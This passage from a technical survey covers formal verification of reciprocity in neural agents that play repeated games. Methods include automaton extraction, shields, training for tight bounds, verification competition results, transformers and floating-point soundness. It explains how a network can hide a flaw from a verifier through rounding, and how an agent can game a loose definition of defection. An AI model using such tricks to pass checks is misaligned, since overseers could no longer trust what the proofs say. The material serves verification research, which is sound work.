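The proofs also do not concern reciprocity. Both properties are about health, and the network receives only its own agent's health. More importantly, the model does not let agents observe who took an action or how many did. In a two-player game, an agent that cooperated and learns that someone defected would still know who it was. With three or more players, it cannot tell which of the others defected, so the model cannot express "punish the player who defected".

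It could express a collective version, in which an agent that cooperated in one round defects in the next if anyone else defected. This would also punish the players who had cooperated, as overharvesting in response to overharvesting does. The rule would also fit the guarding game poorly, because agents have to rest between turns to survive, so an agent that rests may be recovering rather than defecting.

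The proofs also assume that every agent is a copy of the same template. A guarantee that an agent never defects first should cover opponents with other policies, but these proofs cover them only if those policies are among the choices the template allows.

The experiment is a small test of the method's neural part. Health has only five possible values, so we could run the network on each and replace it with a table of the results. Older methods of parameterized verification, which need no neural verifier, could then check the colony. The new method is more useful when the network has real-valued inputs, but Kouvaros and colleagues did not test that case.

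### Published proofs about cooperation

Other work has come closer to cooperation or punishment in trained agents, but each result lacks something that a proof of reciprocity would need. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied teams of five to seven simulated drones that search for targets and send each other messages. They trained a decision tree to imitate each drone's network. The trees matched 97.9 percent of the networks' decisions and, according to a probabilistic model checker, satisfied 16 of 18 properties.

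Some of these properties are labeled "cooperation" but describe teamwork, such as whether another drone signals a discovery within ten steps after a target is found. The verdicts apply to the trees, not the networks, and the model checker relied on estimates of how neighboring drones behave. Farooq and Iqbal used simulations to check whether the safety results carry over to the networks, and the probabilities differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence for the properties they tested, but it does not prove that they hold for the networks.

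Economists, by contrast, study punishment because sellers can use the threat of it to keep prices high. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) define a punishment strategy as a policy whose action probabilities differ by more than some ε depending on whether the opponent has just defected. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The distance is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for an agent that always cooperates.

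This definition is much weaker than "always punishes defection". An agent that defects after 10 percent of defections and at no other time has a distance of 0.1, which meets the definition if ε is below 0.1. An agent that reverses tit-for-tat, cooperating after defection and defecting after cooperation, has a distance of 1, the same as tit-for-tat. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that when two-player Q-learning settles at an equilibrium based on such threats, a large enough penalty on the distance removes the punishment. For deep networks, they report only experiments.

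*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, two Q-learners that start by always defecting learn a cooperative policy called Pavlov. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The proof requires self-play, and it concerns the learning process, so it does not verify any particular trained network. Pavlov does not punish every defection, because it cooperates after both players defect. An opponent that always defects therefore alternates between 5 points and 1.

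The closest result is in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026), which studies whether a language model can understand small recurrent networks from their weights alone. Each network has 1,218 weights and a hidden state of 32 numbers, and its only inputs are the opponent's last move and a marker for the first round. Some were trained to imitate a known strategy. Before using one of these, Crayton compared it with its target strategy on every sequence of opponent moves up to a fixed length.

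If the target is tit-for-tat, a network that passes this test never defects first and always punishes defection for that many rounds. Tit-for-tat was among the targets, and networks probably learned it by imitation. The test covers every sequence of opponent moves, so it amounts to a proof for a short match. Ten rounds require only 1,024 sequences.

The language model also recovered a network's strategy as a small state machine in 62 of 66 attempts, where success meant that the machine matched the network on all sequences of up to ten moves. Such a machine is easy to check for games of unlimited length, but this agreement does not prove that the network will follow the machine on longer sequences.

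As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a proof that a network trained by reinforcement learning never defects first or always punishes defection, though the relevant work is spread across several fields and an example may have gone unnoticed. The theory is also still developing. *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (Gutierrez, 2026) describes as limited the formal foundations for multi-agent systems that combine neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

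Ordinary model checking is enough to verify a small agent whose network sees only the last few rounds, so computing power does not explain the gap for such agents. Researchers who build neural verifiers have mostly tested them on collisions, balance and navigation instead.

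## Policies built so that the property can be proved

The methods described so far take the trained network as given. A developer who wants to guarantee reciprocity can also make the agent easier to verify by replacing the network with a simpler copy, writing part of the policy by hand, blocking forbidden actions, or training the network in a way that simplifies the proof. Each change can cause the agent to lose some of what it learned.

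### Extracting a finite automaton

A recurrent network's hidden state can take infinitely many values, but sometimes only a few distinctions among them affect its behavior. The reciprocating agent from the section on endless play computes h′ = ReLU(0.5h + d) and defects if h′ is at least 0.6. Six states are enough to describe everything it does:

| State | Hidden number | Agent's move | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
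|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.4 | C | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | C | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | D | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1.2 | D | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 | D | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.6 to 2 | D | 4 | 6 |

This table is a finite automaton. The agent starts in state 1. A number on the border between two ranges belongs to the higher one. To prove that the automaton matches the network, we check that each update takes a whole range into a single range. From state 4, for example, a cooperative move halves the hidden number, which puts it between 0.4 and 0.6, in state 2. The proof needs twelve such checks, plus six to confirm the agent's moves, and each involves only one step of the network.

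The table then proves the properties for matches of any length. Every entry in the last column is a state in which the agent defects, so it always punishes. State 1 leads back to itself while the opponent cooperates, so the agent never defects first.

Finding such a table for a trained network is harder. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query: what the network outputs on a given sequence, and whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every sequence. They answer the first by running the network, but can answer the second only approximately. To do so, they divide the hidden states into regions, starting with one, and compare the network's movement between regions with the automaton. When the two disagree, they run the network on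 the sequence in question. The result either corrects the automaton or shows that they need to split a region.

The networks accept or reject strings of symbols. An agent that cooperates or defects after a sequence of opponent moves performs the same kind of task, so the method would carry over directly. The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven small standard languages in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 further experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on.

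The method is also good at finding failures. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted a string with no @ sign. The extraction then ran out of time, and its last proposed automaton, with 134 states, was hardly better than chance on the training strings.

Every counterexample the method returns is real, but Weiss and colleagues note that a successful search does not guarantee that the automaton and the network are equivalent. In one experiment, the search stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. A proof about the automaton therefore applies to the network only after a further check, like the eighteen steps above.

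Some agents have no equivalent finite automaton. An agent that must punish every defection twice has to count the punishments it has yet to carry out, and that number can grow without limit. Weiss and colleagues met the same problem in networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses. Each automaton they extracted could handle nesting only up to some depth, and each new counterexample raised that depth by one.

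### Deploying the copy

If the developer deploys the automaton instead of the network, the two no longer have to be equivalent, and what matters is how well the automaton plays. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, measured this on six Atari games. They added a small network, called a bottleneck, to each trained network to compress its hidden state into a list of values that can only be −1, 0 or 1. A second bottleneck did the same for the observations. They adjusted the combined network to match the original's action probabilities, recorded its states and transitions during play, and merged states that behaved identically. The table shows the best-scoring automaton for each game.

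| Game | Network's score | Copy's score | States in copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 13 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 6 |

Koul and colleagues traced the losses to rare situations. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the copy fails to press it and runs out of time. This weakness is more serious in a repeated game, where an opponent can create rare situations on purpose. The copy's table also contains only transitions that occurred in recorded play. The developer has to fill any gaps, and could choose moves that preserve the desired property.

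Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, combine this kind of extraction with model checking. If the extracted copy violates the property, they check how random its choices are in the states responsible. Nearly uniform choices suggest that the network needs more training there. Otherwise, they give the copy more memory. In their largest task, an agent had to avoid obstacles on a grid with about 160,000 states. A copy with nine memory states reached the target with 98 percent probability, and the whole procedure took 8,173 seconds.

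Carr and colleagues say the copies are within 2 percent of the optimum, but in two of their tasks the copy's cost is 9 to 10 percent higher than the best solver's. They do not give the original networks' scores, so we cannot tell how much the extraction reduced performance.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also look for the environment in which the copy does worst. Starting with a finite list of environments, they train a recurrent network, extract a copy, find the copy's worst environment on the list, add that environment to the training, and repeat. If each environment contained a different opponent, the final copy's guarantee would cover the worst opponent on the list, but not opponents outside it. Hudák and colleagues report better results than existing solvers on problems with many states.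 Their guarantees, too, apply only to the copy.

A network can also be copied as a decision tree. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees reached 97.9 percent agreement with their networks, but if the mismatches were independent, a tree and its network would agree on 200 decisions in a row only about 1.4 percent of the time. Copying several agents is harder still, because each tree then acts alongside other trees instead of the original networks. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore grows all the agents' trees together and predicts the other agents' actions from their trees.

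### A written rule with a learned detector

Copying is unnecessary if the reciprocity is implemented outside the network. Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote the punishment rule by hand and used learning for the rest. Once the running total of its partner's estimated gains from deviating exceeds a threshold T, their agent switches from a trained cooperative policy to a trained defecting one for k turns. The rule stores only this total and the number of punishment turns left. The networks have no hidden state.

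The proof for this design has two parts. Ordinary program verification can establish that the code follows the rule, and a second check has to show that the cooperative policy actually cooperates. In the version of the Coin Game that Lerer and Peysakhovich used, the board has 25 cells and at most one coin, which is red or blue. That makes at most 25 × 25 × 51 = 31,875 situations, so we could run the network on all of them and see whether it ever takes a coin of the wrong color.

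The remaining part is the detector. Suppose we can prove that each estimated gain is within ε of the true one. Even if the partner cooperates and gains nothing, the estimated total can reach nε after n rounds. With a punishment threshold of T = 5 and ε = 0.1, the agent is guaranteed not to punish an innocent partner only for the first 50 rounds. Lerer and Peysakhovich also warn that any bias in a learned estimate accumulates over time.

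The method mostly avoids a learned estimate by simulating the game many times from the current position, with and without the partner's deviation, and comparing the partner's average scores. If the partner did not deviate, the gain is set to exactly zero, so a partner that follows the cooperative policy exactly is never punished, however long the match. Errors in the estimated gain can still affect partners that cooperate in other ways.

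We could extend the guarantee to those partners by letting old gains fade:

new total = 0.9 × old total + estimated gain

The error in the total then never exceeds ε/(1 − 0.9) = 10ε, or 1 point in this example. The agent always punishes when the true total is above 6 and never does when it is below 4. Between 4 and 6, it may do either. However, a partner can take up to 0.4 points per round indefinitely without being punished. Proving a value for ε is also hard, because it requires knowing the true gains. Simulation can keep the error below ε only with high probability.

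In Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments with the Coin Game, two such agents scored an average of 63 points each, compared with 68 for two agents that always cooperated and 2 for two selfishly trained ones. A partner facing the agent scored 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting, so reciprocity made cooperation worthwhile. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested an agent that treated any departure from its own cooperative policy as a defection and defected forever after. Two of these agents scored only 2 points each, which shows that a simple rule with a poor detector can destroy cooperation even when neither agent is trying to exploit the other.

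*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) presents an agent that learns during play to reciprocate the behavior of others. The paper reports that this agent led selfish learners toward cooperation in games with two and five players. Such an agent is harder to verify because its weights keep changing, so a proof about the weights at the start of a match does not cover the weights later on.

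### Blocking forbidden actions

A shield is a separate program that prevents the agent from taking forbidden actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two types. A pre-shield removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, and a post-shield replaces a forbidden choice with an allowed one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a shield for "never defects first" blocks defection until the opponent has defected, so it only has to store whether that has happened. The proof does not depend on the network, which can have any size and any kind of memory. Even a softmax policy satisfies the property, because the shield removes defection from the options before the policy samples an action.

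The guarantee depends on what the shield observes. If the shield mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, it lifts the block too early, and the agent can defect first. Mistaking a defection for cooperation only keeps the block in place longer, which cannot violate this property. The shield therefore enforces "never defects first" for every possible network if and only if it never mistakes cooperation for defection before the opponent's first defection. A shield that misread one cooperative move in 1,000 would lift the block by mistake in about 18 percent of 200-round matches against an opponent that always cooperates.

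A shield for "always punishes defection" has the opposite weakness, because it must never miss a defection. If we enforce both properties, the network determines the agent's action only when the opponent has just cooperated but defected earlier. Against opponents that always cooperate or always defect, the shield determines every action. If we also require forgiveness after one round of cooperation, the agent plays tit-for-tat whatever the network has learned.

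How many points an agent loses by using a shield depends on the opponent. A shield for "never defects first" prevents the agent from exploiting an opponent that always cooperates, which would earn it 5 points per round instead of 3. Against tit-for-tat, the agent loses at most the 2 extra points it would get from defecting in the last round. Against an opponent that always defects, it loses 1 point, in the first round.

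Grid worlds need a more complex shield, because an action that is harmless now may make a violation unavoidable later. For each state and action, Pranger and Könighofer's tool calculates the risk of an eventual violation if the agent plays as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold. If no action is below the threshold, it allows the least risky ones, so a violation is still possible. The developer has to supply a correct model of the environment and a way to translate observations into the model's states. The tool lists these states one by one, which limits it to small environments.

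Shielding can also improve an agent's score. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shielded agent learned quickly because the shield handled avoidance and the agent only had to learn the route. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary well and scored poorly throughout training. The experiments involved a single learning agent, so they do not show what happens when several shielded agents learn together.

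The guarding game shows how shields could interfere with coordination. If each agent has its own shield, and each shield must ensure that at least one agent guards in every round whatever the other agents do, then every shield must make its own agent guard. All the agents then guard at once and die in the second round, just as they would if every willing agent had to guard. A single shield for the whole colony could choose one guard per round and let three agents survive by taking turns, but it would need access to every agent's health and control over every agent's choice.

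Pranger and Könighofer mention a method that uses a neural verifier to find the regions where a policy is unsafe and activates a shield only there. Finding these regions exactly can be slow. Marzari and colleagues report a benchmark on an aircraft collision avoidance task in which an exact method took 6,352 seconds. A faster method took 12.8 seconds but found only 90.8 percent of the unsafe region. A shield that relied on the faster method would leave the rest unprotected.

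### Training for tight bounds

The developer can also keep the network in full control and train it so that a simple verifier succeeds. The agent that always cooperates from the section on single decisions shows how. For observations between 0 and 1, its score s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is always 0.5, but interval bounds allow −0.5, because they combine the lowest h₁, which is 1, with the highest h₂, which is also 1. If we replace the weight of h₂ with a variable v, the interval lower bound becomes

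1 − v − 0.5 = 0.5 − v

Training can include a penalty whenever this bound is negative. Because the bound is an ordinary formula in the network's weights, gradient descent can raise it just as it improves the score. Reducing v from 1 to 0.4 gives a lower bound of 0.1, which lets the verifier prove that the agent always cooperates, even though the agent's behavior in this range is the same as before.

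The penalty can also target unstable ReLUs. Each ReLU that becomes stable halves the number of combinations an exact verifier may have to consider, so stabilizing ten can reduce that number by a factor of 1,024. Tight bounds are useful even without an exact verifier. In Marzari and colleagues' comparison of tools on reinforcement learning policies, bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers as the number of questions grew.

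For recurrent networks, training can limit how strongly the old hidden state affects the new one. In the reciprocating agent, each update halves the influence of the past. Its hidden number never exceeds 2, so everything before the last three moves contributes at most 2/8 = 0.25. We can therefore verify the agent by checking the eight possible sequences of the opponent's last three moves, adding a range from 0 to 0.25 to each for everything earlier.

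This check determines the agent's reply to seven of the eight sequences, which is enough to prove punishment and forgiveness within two rounds for endless play. Neither property restricts the reply to the eighth sequence, a single defection between two cooperative moves. Forgiveness within two rounds also implies "never defects first" from the third round on, so we only have to check the first two rounds separately.

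The same argument works for a network with many hidden numbers if every update always shrinks the distance between any two hidden states by a fixed factor. With a factor of one half, events more than ten moves ago have less than a thousandth of their original influence. The number of sequences to check still doubles with each move we include, so this approach would be impractical with a factor close to 1, because we would have to include many more moves.

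The drawback is a loss of long-term memory. The earlier agent with w = 0.9 punishes a single defection for 44 rounds. With w = 0.5, it would have to distinguish a hidden number of about 10⁻¹³ from zero to do the same. This limit makes it harder for a secret opening sequence to determine the agent's behavior for the rest of a match, but it also rules out useful long-term strategies, such as keeping a reliable record of an opponent's overall cooperation rate.

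### How much learned behavior survives

Published scores allow only a rough comparison. Koul and colleagues' best copies kept between 55 and 100 percent of the original network's score. When paired with each other, Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents earned 93 percent as much as agents that always cooperated. A shield changes nothing when the network already chooses allowed actions, but it can fully determine the action when the rules allow only one. There is no comparable figure for a reciprocating agent trained for tight bounds, and the loss would depend on how much the agent's play relies on long memory.

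Average scores are also a poor measure of whether an agent still reciprocates. If the usual opponents never defect, a copy of the agent can score as well as the original even if it has lost the ability to punish defection.

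## How far the proofs reach: larger networks and realistic environments

Researchers have verified only small agents over several rounds. In Simple Spread, for example, each agent's network had two recurrent layers of eight nodes. Whether similar proofs are possible for larger agents depends on what makes the calculation slow.

### What makes a proof expensive

For an exact encoding, the main cost comes from the yes-or-no variables. Each ReLU that the bounds leave undecided needs one, and each round adds another copy of every agent's network. The networks therefore contribute

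agents × rounds × undecided ReLUs per network

If two agents play ten rounds and each has 50 undecided ReLUs per round, the encoding needs 2 × 10 × 50 = 1,000 yes-or-no variables. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the number of variables grows only linearly with the number of rounds. If one copy of the system needs m variables, t rounds need at most (t + 1)·m. But each additional variable doubles the number of combinations, and 1,000 variables have about 10^301. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, yet the running times in Simple Spread still grew almost exponentially with the number of rounds.

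The estimate of 1,000 is probably too low, because bounds usually get looser from round to round and leave more ReLUs undecided. If each network has 50 undecided ReLUs in the first round and five more in each later round, the total for two agents is 1,450.

Replacing the second network with an opponent that can make any move reduces the number of variables. The opponent's two options add two variables per round, so ten rounds need 520 variables, 500 for the agent's network and 20 for the opponent. The proof then covers every opponent instead of one, but the wider range of situations may leave more of the agent's ReLUs undecided.

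Network size matters less than one might expect, because a ReLU that stays in one mode needs no variable. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x + 2) is always active and equals x + 2. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 2 has the same value but contains two ReLUs that can each be active or inactive. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

### The 2026 verification competition

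Developers of neural verifiers compare their tools every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools, which ran on 30 sets of questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 25 sets for the year before.

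α,β-CROWN, which combines the bound propagation and branch-and-bound methods described earlier, won in 2026. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or about 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that only searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, answered 46 percent, so almost half of the questions required no branching.

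Other questions remain hard even for the winner. One set uses image classifiers that researchers had trained to be provably robust. This training helps verification, but some proofs still take a long time. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about these networks and ran out of time on 2,994. For one network, it failed to finish 14 percent. Another set, Relusplitter, rewrites the networks in existing questions so that they compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs.

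Few of these networks are policies. Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on small ReLU policies with discrete actions, including agents for Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Dubin's rejoin, a formation-flying task. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu but differed widely on these policies, where α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl showed promising results. Finding all the observations on which a policy acts unsafely was much harder than determining whether any existed. The tool PREMAP found 75 to 79 percent of the unsafe region on the three tasks in 32 to 656 seconds. All of these tests concerned single decisions under sensor noise. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for comparing tools on behavior over several steps.

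### Why large networks do not mean large closed loops

The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but its inclusion does not show that verifiers can handle agents of that size.

The VGG16 questions concern small changes to a particular image, sometimes to a single pixel, so most ReLUs are likely to stay in one mode. A proof about an agent's behavior must cover every situation that can arise in play, which usually means that many more ReLUs could be in either mode. A closed-loop proof must also include a copy of the network for each round, together with a model of the environment.

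An inductive invariant avoids the repeated copies, but the one-step check must then cover the whole invariant. Two sets of questions in the competition use this kind of check. The first, cersyve, requires a proof that a control system never leaves a set of safe states, and the check covers the entire range of possible states. Its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, even though each includes both the controller and the physics. The second concerns the stability of a simulated drone, and its network has 275 parameters. VGG16 is at least tens of thousands of times larger than any of these networks.

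The competition could include multi-agent questions in the future, but none of its 30 sets is a repeated game. The first version of its standard format for properties could not describe several networks, or several uses of the same network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, supports multiple networks, so it can describe two agents over a few rounds.

### Transformers and language-model agents

Current language models are transformers, which do not fit the exact encoding because their attention layers use operations that are not piecewise linear. These layers multiply values that both depend on the input, then apply softmax. Bound propagation can still give limits on the outputs of both operations, but it loses precision. For example, if a layer multiplies x by itself, with x between −1 and 1, the result is never negative, but a method that treats the two factors as independent allows results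 as low as −1.

Marzari and colleagues point out another problem, which is that a transformer has no hidden state summarizing the past and instead rereads a growing history at every step. An invariant for a recurrent agent is a set of fixed-length hidden states, whereas for a transformer it has to be a set of histories. Once the history is longer than the transformer can read, the agent sees only the most recent rounds, so the number of possible inputs is finite. But for a window of 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, there are 4^100 possible inputs, or about 10^60.

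*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes bounding methods for recurrent language networks and one for transformers, DeepT. These methods certify that small changes to an input leave the network's classification unchanged. The 2026 competition included questions about two small vision transformers, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them, and they classified only about 60 percent of images correctly. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large. Ladner and colleagues cite a newer attempt, *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), which works toward bounds for large GPT models.

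Verifiers can also check a small network that works alongside a language model. In safeNLP, another set of questions from the competition, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden nodes sorts the sentences into two classes. One of its tasks is to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generated variants of each question and put the smallest box around the resulting numbers. Verifiers then had to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. A similar network could recognize messages that announce a defection. But the proof would not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new way of phrasing the message could fall outside the box.

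We can check how a language model plays a short match of the plain prisoner's dilemma by trying every history, without a neural verifier. This works if the prompt is fixed, the model always gives the same answer to the same text, and the only messages are the two moves. Checking "always punishes defection" for ten rounds takes 511 queries. Trying every history becomes impossible once the players can also chat, since a ten-word message from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10^47 forms.

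Published work on negotiating language models has therefore checked messages while the agents run, rather than proving properties of their policies. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) add such a check to Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents from different organizations delegate tasks and negotiate. The protocol specifies how messages travel but doesn't check whether an offer makes sense. Their program compares each message with the rules of the negotiation, such as whose turn it is to make an offer, and can repair a message that breaks them before the other agent receives it.

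They tested two language models, with 30 negotiations per condition. In free conversation, one model reached agreement about 97 percent of the time and the other 93 percent. With a structured protocol, both reached agreement every time. The difference is one failed negotiation for the first model and two for the second, so it could easily be luck. With 30 successes out of 30, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. The check also made the outcomes less variable.

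A second experiment used a sealed-bid auction in which no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. One model bid its true value in all 30 auctions. The other did so in only one, though its bids were usually close. The theorem about the auction correctly describes what is best for a bidder, but it does not determine what a particular model will bid.

A message check works much like a shield, so it could enforce "never defects first" for any language model whose moves all pass through the check. It cannot detect a defection that happens elsewhere, for example when an agent agrees to share a task and then does its part badly.

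### From a proof to an agent's conduct

Suppose a verifier has proved that an agent never defects first and always punishes defection. To conclude that the running agent will reciprocate, we need five further premises:

1. The formulas express what we mean by reciprocity.
2. The environment model covers everything that can happen in the game.
3. Real opponents make only the moves that the model allows.
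4. The running program computes the same actions as the verified network.
5. The solver's verdict is correct.

In Cleanup, a formula can fail to express reciprocity. If an agent counts as defecting only when it has not cleaned for k steps, it can clean for one step in every k and never count as defecting, while doing almost no work. The best protection is to test a formula on simple policies before using it on a network. Tit-for-tat should pass, and agents that always defect or clean just enough to avoid counting as defectors should fail. In this case, the test would lead us to count the waste removed instead of the steps spent cleaning. We may still overlook a loophole, but a one-line formula is much easier to examine than a network's weights.

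The environment model is exact for the prisoner's dilemma, because the rules fit in a small table. For physical tasks it is usually an approximation. The Cart Pole proofs, for example, replaced sines and cosines with straight line segments. The drone benchmark replaces the physics itself with a small network trained to imitate it, so a proof of stability applies to that network and not directly to the physics.

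A proof that relies on an approximation can still be valid if we know how large the error is. Between 0 and 0.5 radians, a straight line that joins the ends of the sine curve is never more than 0.008 below it. If the model allows every value from the line up to 0.008 above it, the true sine is always included, and a proof for the model also holds for the real curve. Cutting the segment in half reduces the error to about 0.003 but adds yes-or-no variables to the encoding. This method works for known formulas but is less useful for wind, worn parts or other disturbances whose limits nobody knows. Marzari and colleagues leave open whether a guarantee should cover one environment or a whole set of possible ones.

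The model can also be wrong about the start of play. A recurrent agent could carry its hidden state over from an earlier match, as the tournament program Champion could with its count of cooperations. The reciprocating agent that computes h′ = ReLU(0.5h + d) never defects first if h starts at 0. If h is still 2 from the previous match, h′ is 1 in the first round and the agent defects. A proof that starts from h = 0 is correct but does not apply to this match. The developer has to check that the program resets the hidden state, or prove the property for every hidden state that an earlier match could leave behind.

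### Opponents outside the model

In the model of the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent can only cooperate or defect. A real opponent connected over a network might send nothing, send two moves at once, or send text that changes a language model's instructions. The adversary that beat KataGo needed only legal moves, but future adversaries might not limit themselves to legal moves.

In software, the developer can enforce the limit by placing a small program between the players that accepts the two valid moves and treats everything else, including silence, as a defection. The agent then receives only inputs that the model contains, so the premise is true by construction. Checking this program is an ordinary software problem. The message check for Agent2Agent could serve the same purpose if it rejected everything except a short list of fixed messages.

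Because the agent counts silence as defection, it will punish a cooperative partner whose message is lost. Counting silence as cooperation would let an opponent avoid punishment by not replying. As with misread moves, no rule protects the agent from both errors if it can't tell why a message is missing.

Physical environments have no such gate. A pilot can choose an acceleration between the three values in the VerticalCAS model, and no program can turn it into one of them, so the model has to include the whole range of accelerations. This makes the proof harder.

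### Arithmetic

Verifiers usually treat a network's weights and sums as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives slightly more than 0.6, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An agent that defects when the total exceeds 0.6 would defect in the first case and cooperate in the second. Programs that run many additions in parallel may change the order between runs, so the same agent could act differently on the same history.

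Rounding can also hide a deliberate flaw. Suppose d is 1 if the opponent has just defected and 0 otherwise, and the agent computes

(10^16 + d) − 10^16

and defects if the result is above 0.5. In exact arithmetic the result is d, so a verifier will prove that the agent always punishes. A computer with 64-bit numbers cannot represent 10^16 + 1 and rounds it to 10^16. The result is then always 0, and the running agent never punishes anyone.

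*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a method for finding cases in which rounding breaks a complete verifier's guarantee. The paper recommends modeling the rounding in both the verifier and the running program, or using networks that calculate with whole numbers. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers don't become too large for the computer to store.

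A more common precaution is to prove the property with a margin. If rounding can change the difference between two action scores by at most 0.0001, a proof that the difference is always above 0.001 also applies to the running agent. This requires a correct bound on the rounding error. For the agent with 10^16, the error can be 1, so calculating the bound would reveal the problem. In a recurrent agent, rounding errors can also build up, as misreadings do. They stay bounded if each update shrinks the old hidden number by a fixed factor. If the hidden number never fades, the error can grow every round, and no fixed margin is enough for endless play.

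*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verification should target the program as deployed, because an attacker can design a network whose behavior depends on the machine that runs it. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help if the deployed agent still rounds. Developers can fix the order of operations and include that order in the proof. For an agent with few possible inputs, they can also run the deployed program on each one, which removes the need to model its arithmetic separately if the program always calculates in the same way.

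The competition's organizers faced the same gap when judging counterexamples, because an input may slightly violate a property in one program and satisfy it in another. Since 2026, a counterexample that misses the required output by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a tool that claims to have proved the property.

### Solver errors and proof certificates

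Verifiers are large programs, and some of their answers are wrong. The competition's organizers recorded the following numbers of incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the main track.

| Tool | Incorrect or missing |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Not all of these were false proofs. Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous because anyone can detect them by running the network. A false proof can go undetected because, when tools disagree, the organizers accept a violation only if a tool supplies a valid counterexample. To catch more false proofs, the competition includes questions with known answers. One set encodes 3SAT problems as networks, and another contains counterexamples that are hard for ordinary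 searches to find.

A method can make few errors and still be unsound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, estimates their range, and reports that a property holds if the estimated range contains no violation. It reported this 204 times in the main track and had only two incorrect results of any kind. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound because sampling can miss the worst case.

A proof certificate removes the need to trust the solver, because the solver records its proof in steps simple enough for a small, separate program to check. For example, the earlier proof that an agent always cooperates split the observations o into two cases by the sign of o + 1. Its certificate would have one entry per case, giving the bounds on the two ReLUs and the resulting lower bound of 0.1 on s, the score that has to be positive.

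The checker confirms that the two cases cover all observations, that each inequality follows from the network's weights, and that the sums are right. These checks don't depend on how the solver chose the cases. If the checker uses exact fractions, it introduces no rounding error.

For larger networks, the certificate needs an entry for every case left when branch and bound finishes, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. Ladner and colleagues report that research on generating proofs is growing, and say a long-term goal is to require tools to supply them. With that requirement, it would also matter less who wrote the verifier. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 with no recorded errors, was developed over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. If it supplied certificates, users could rely on its proofs without reviewing its code.

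### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

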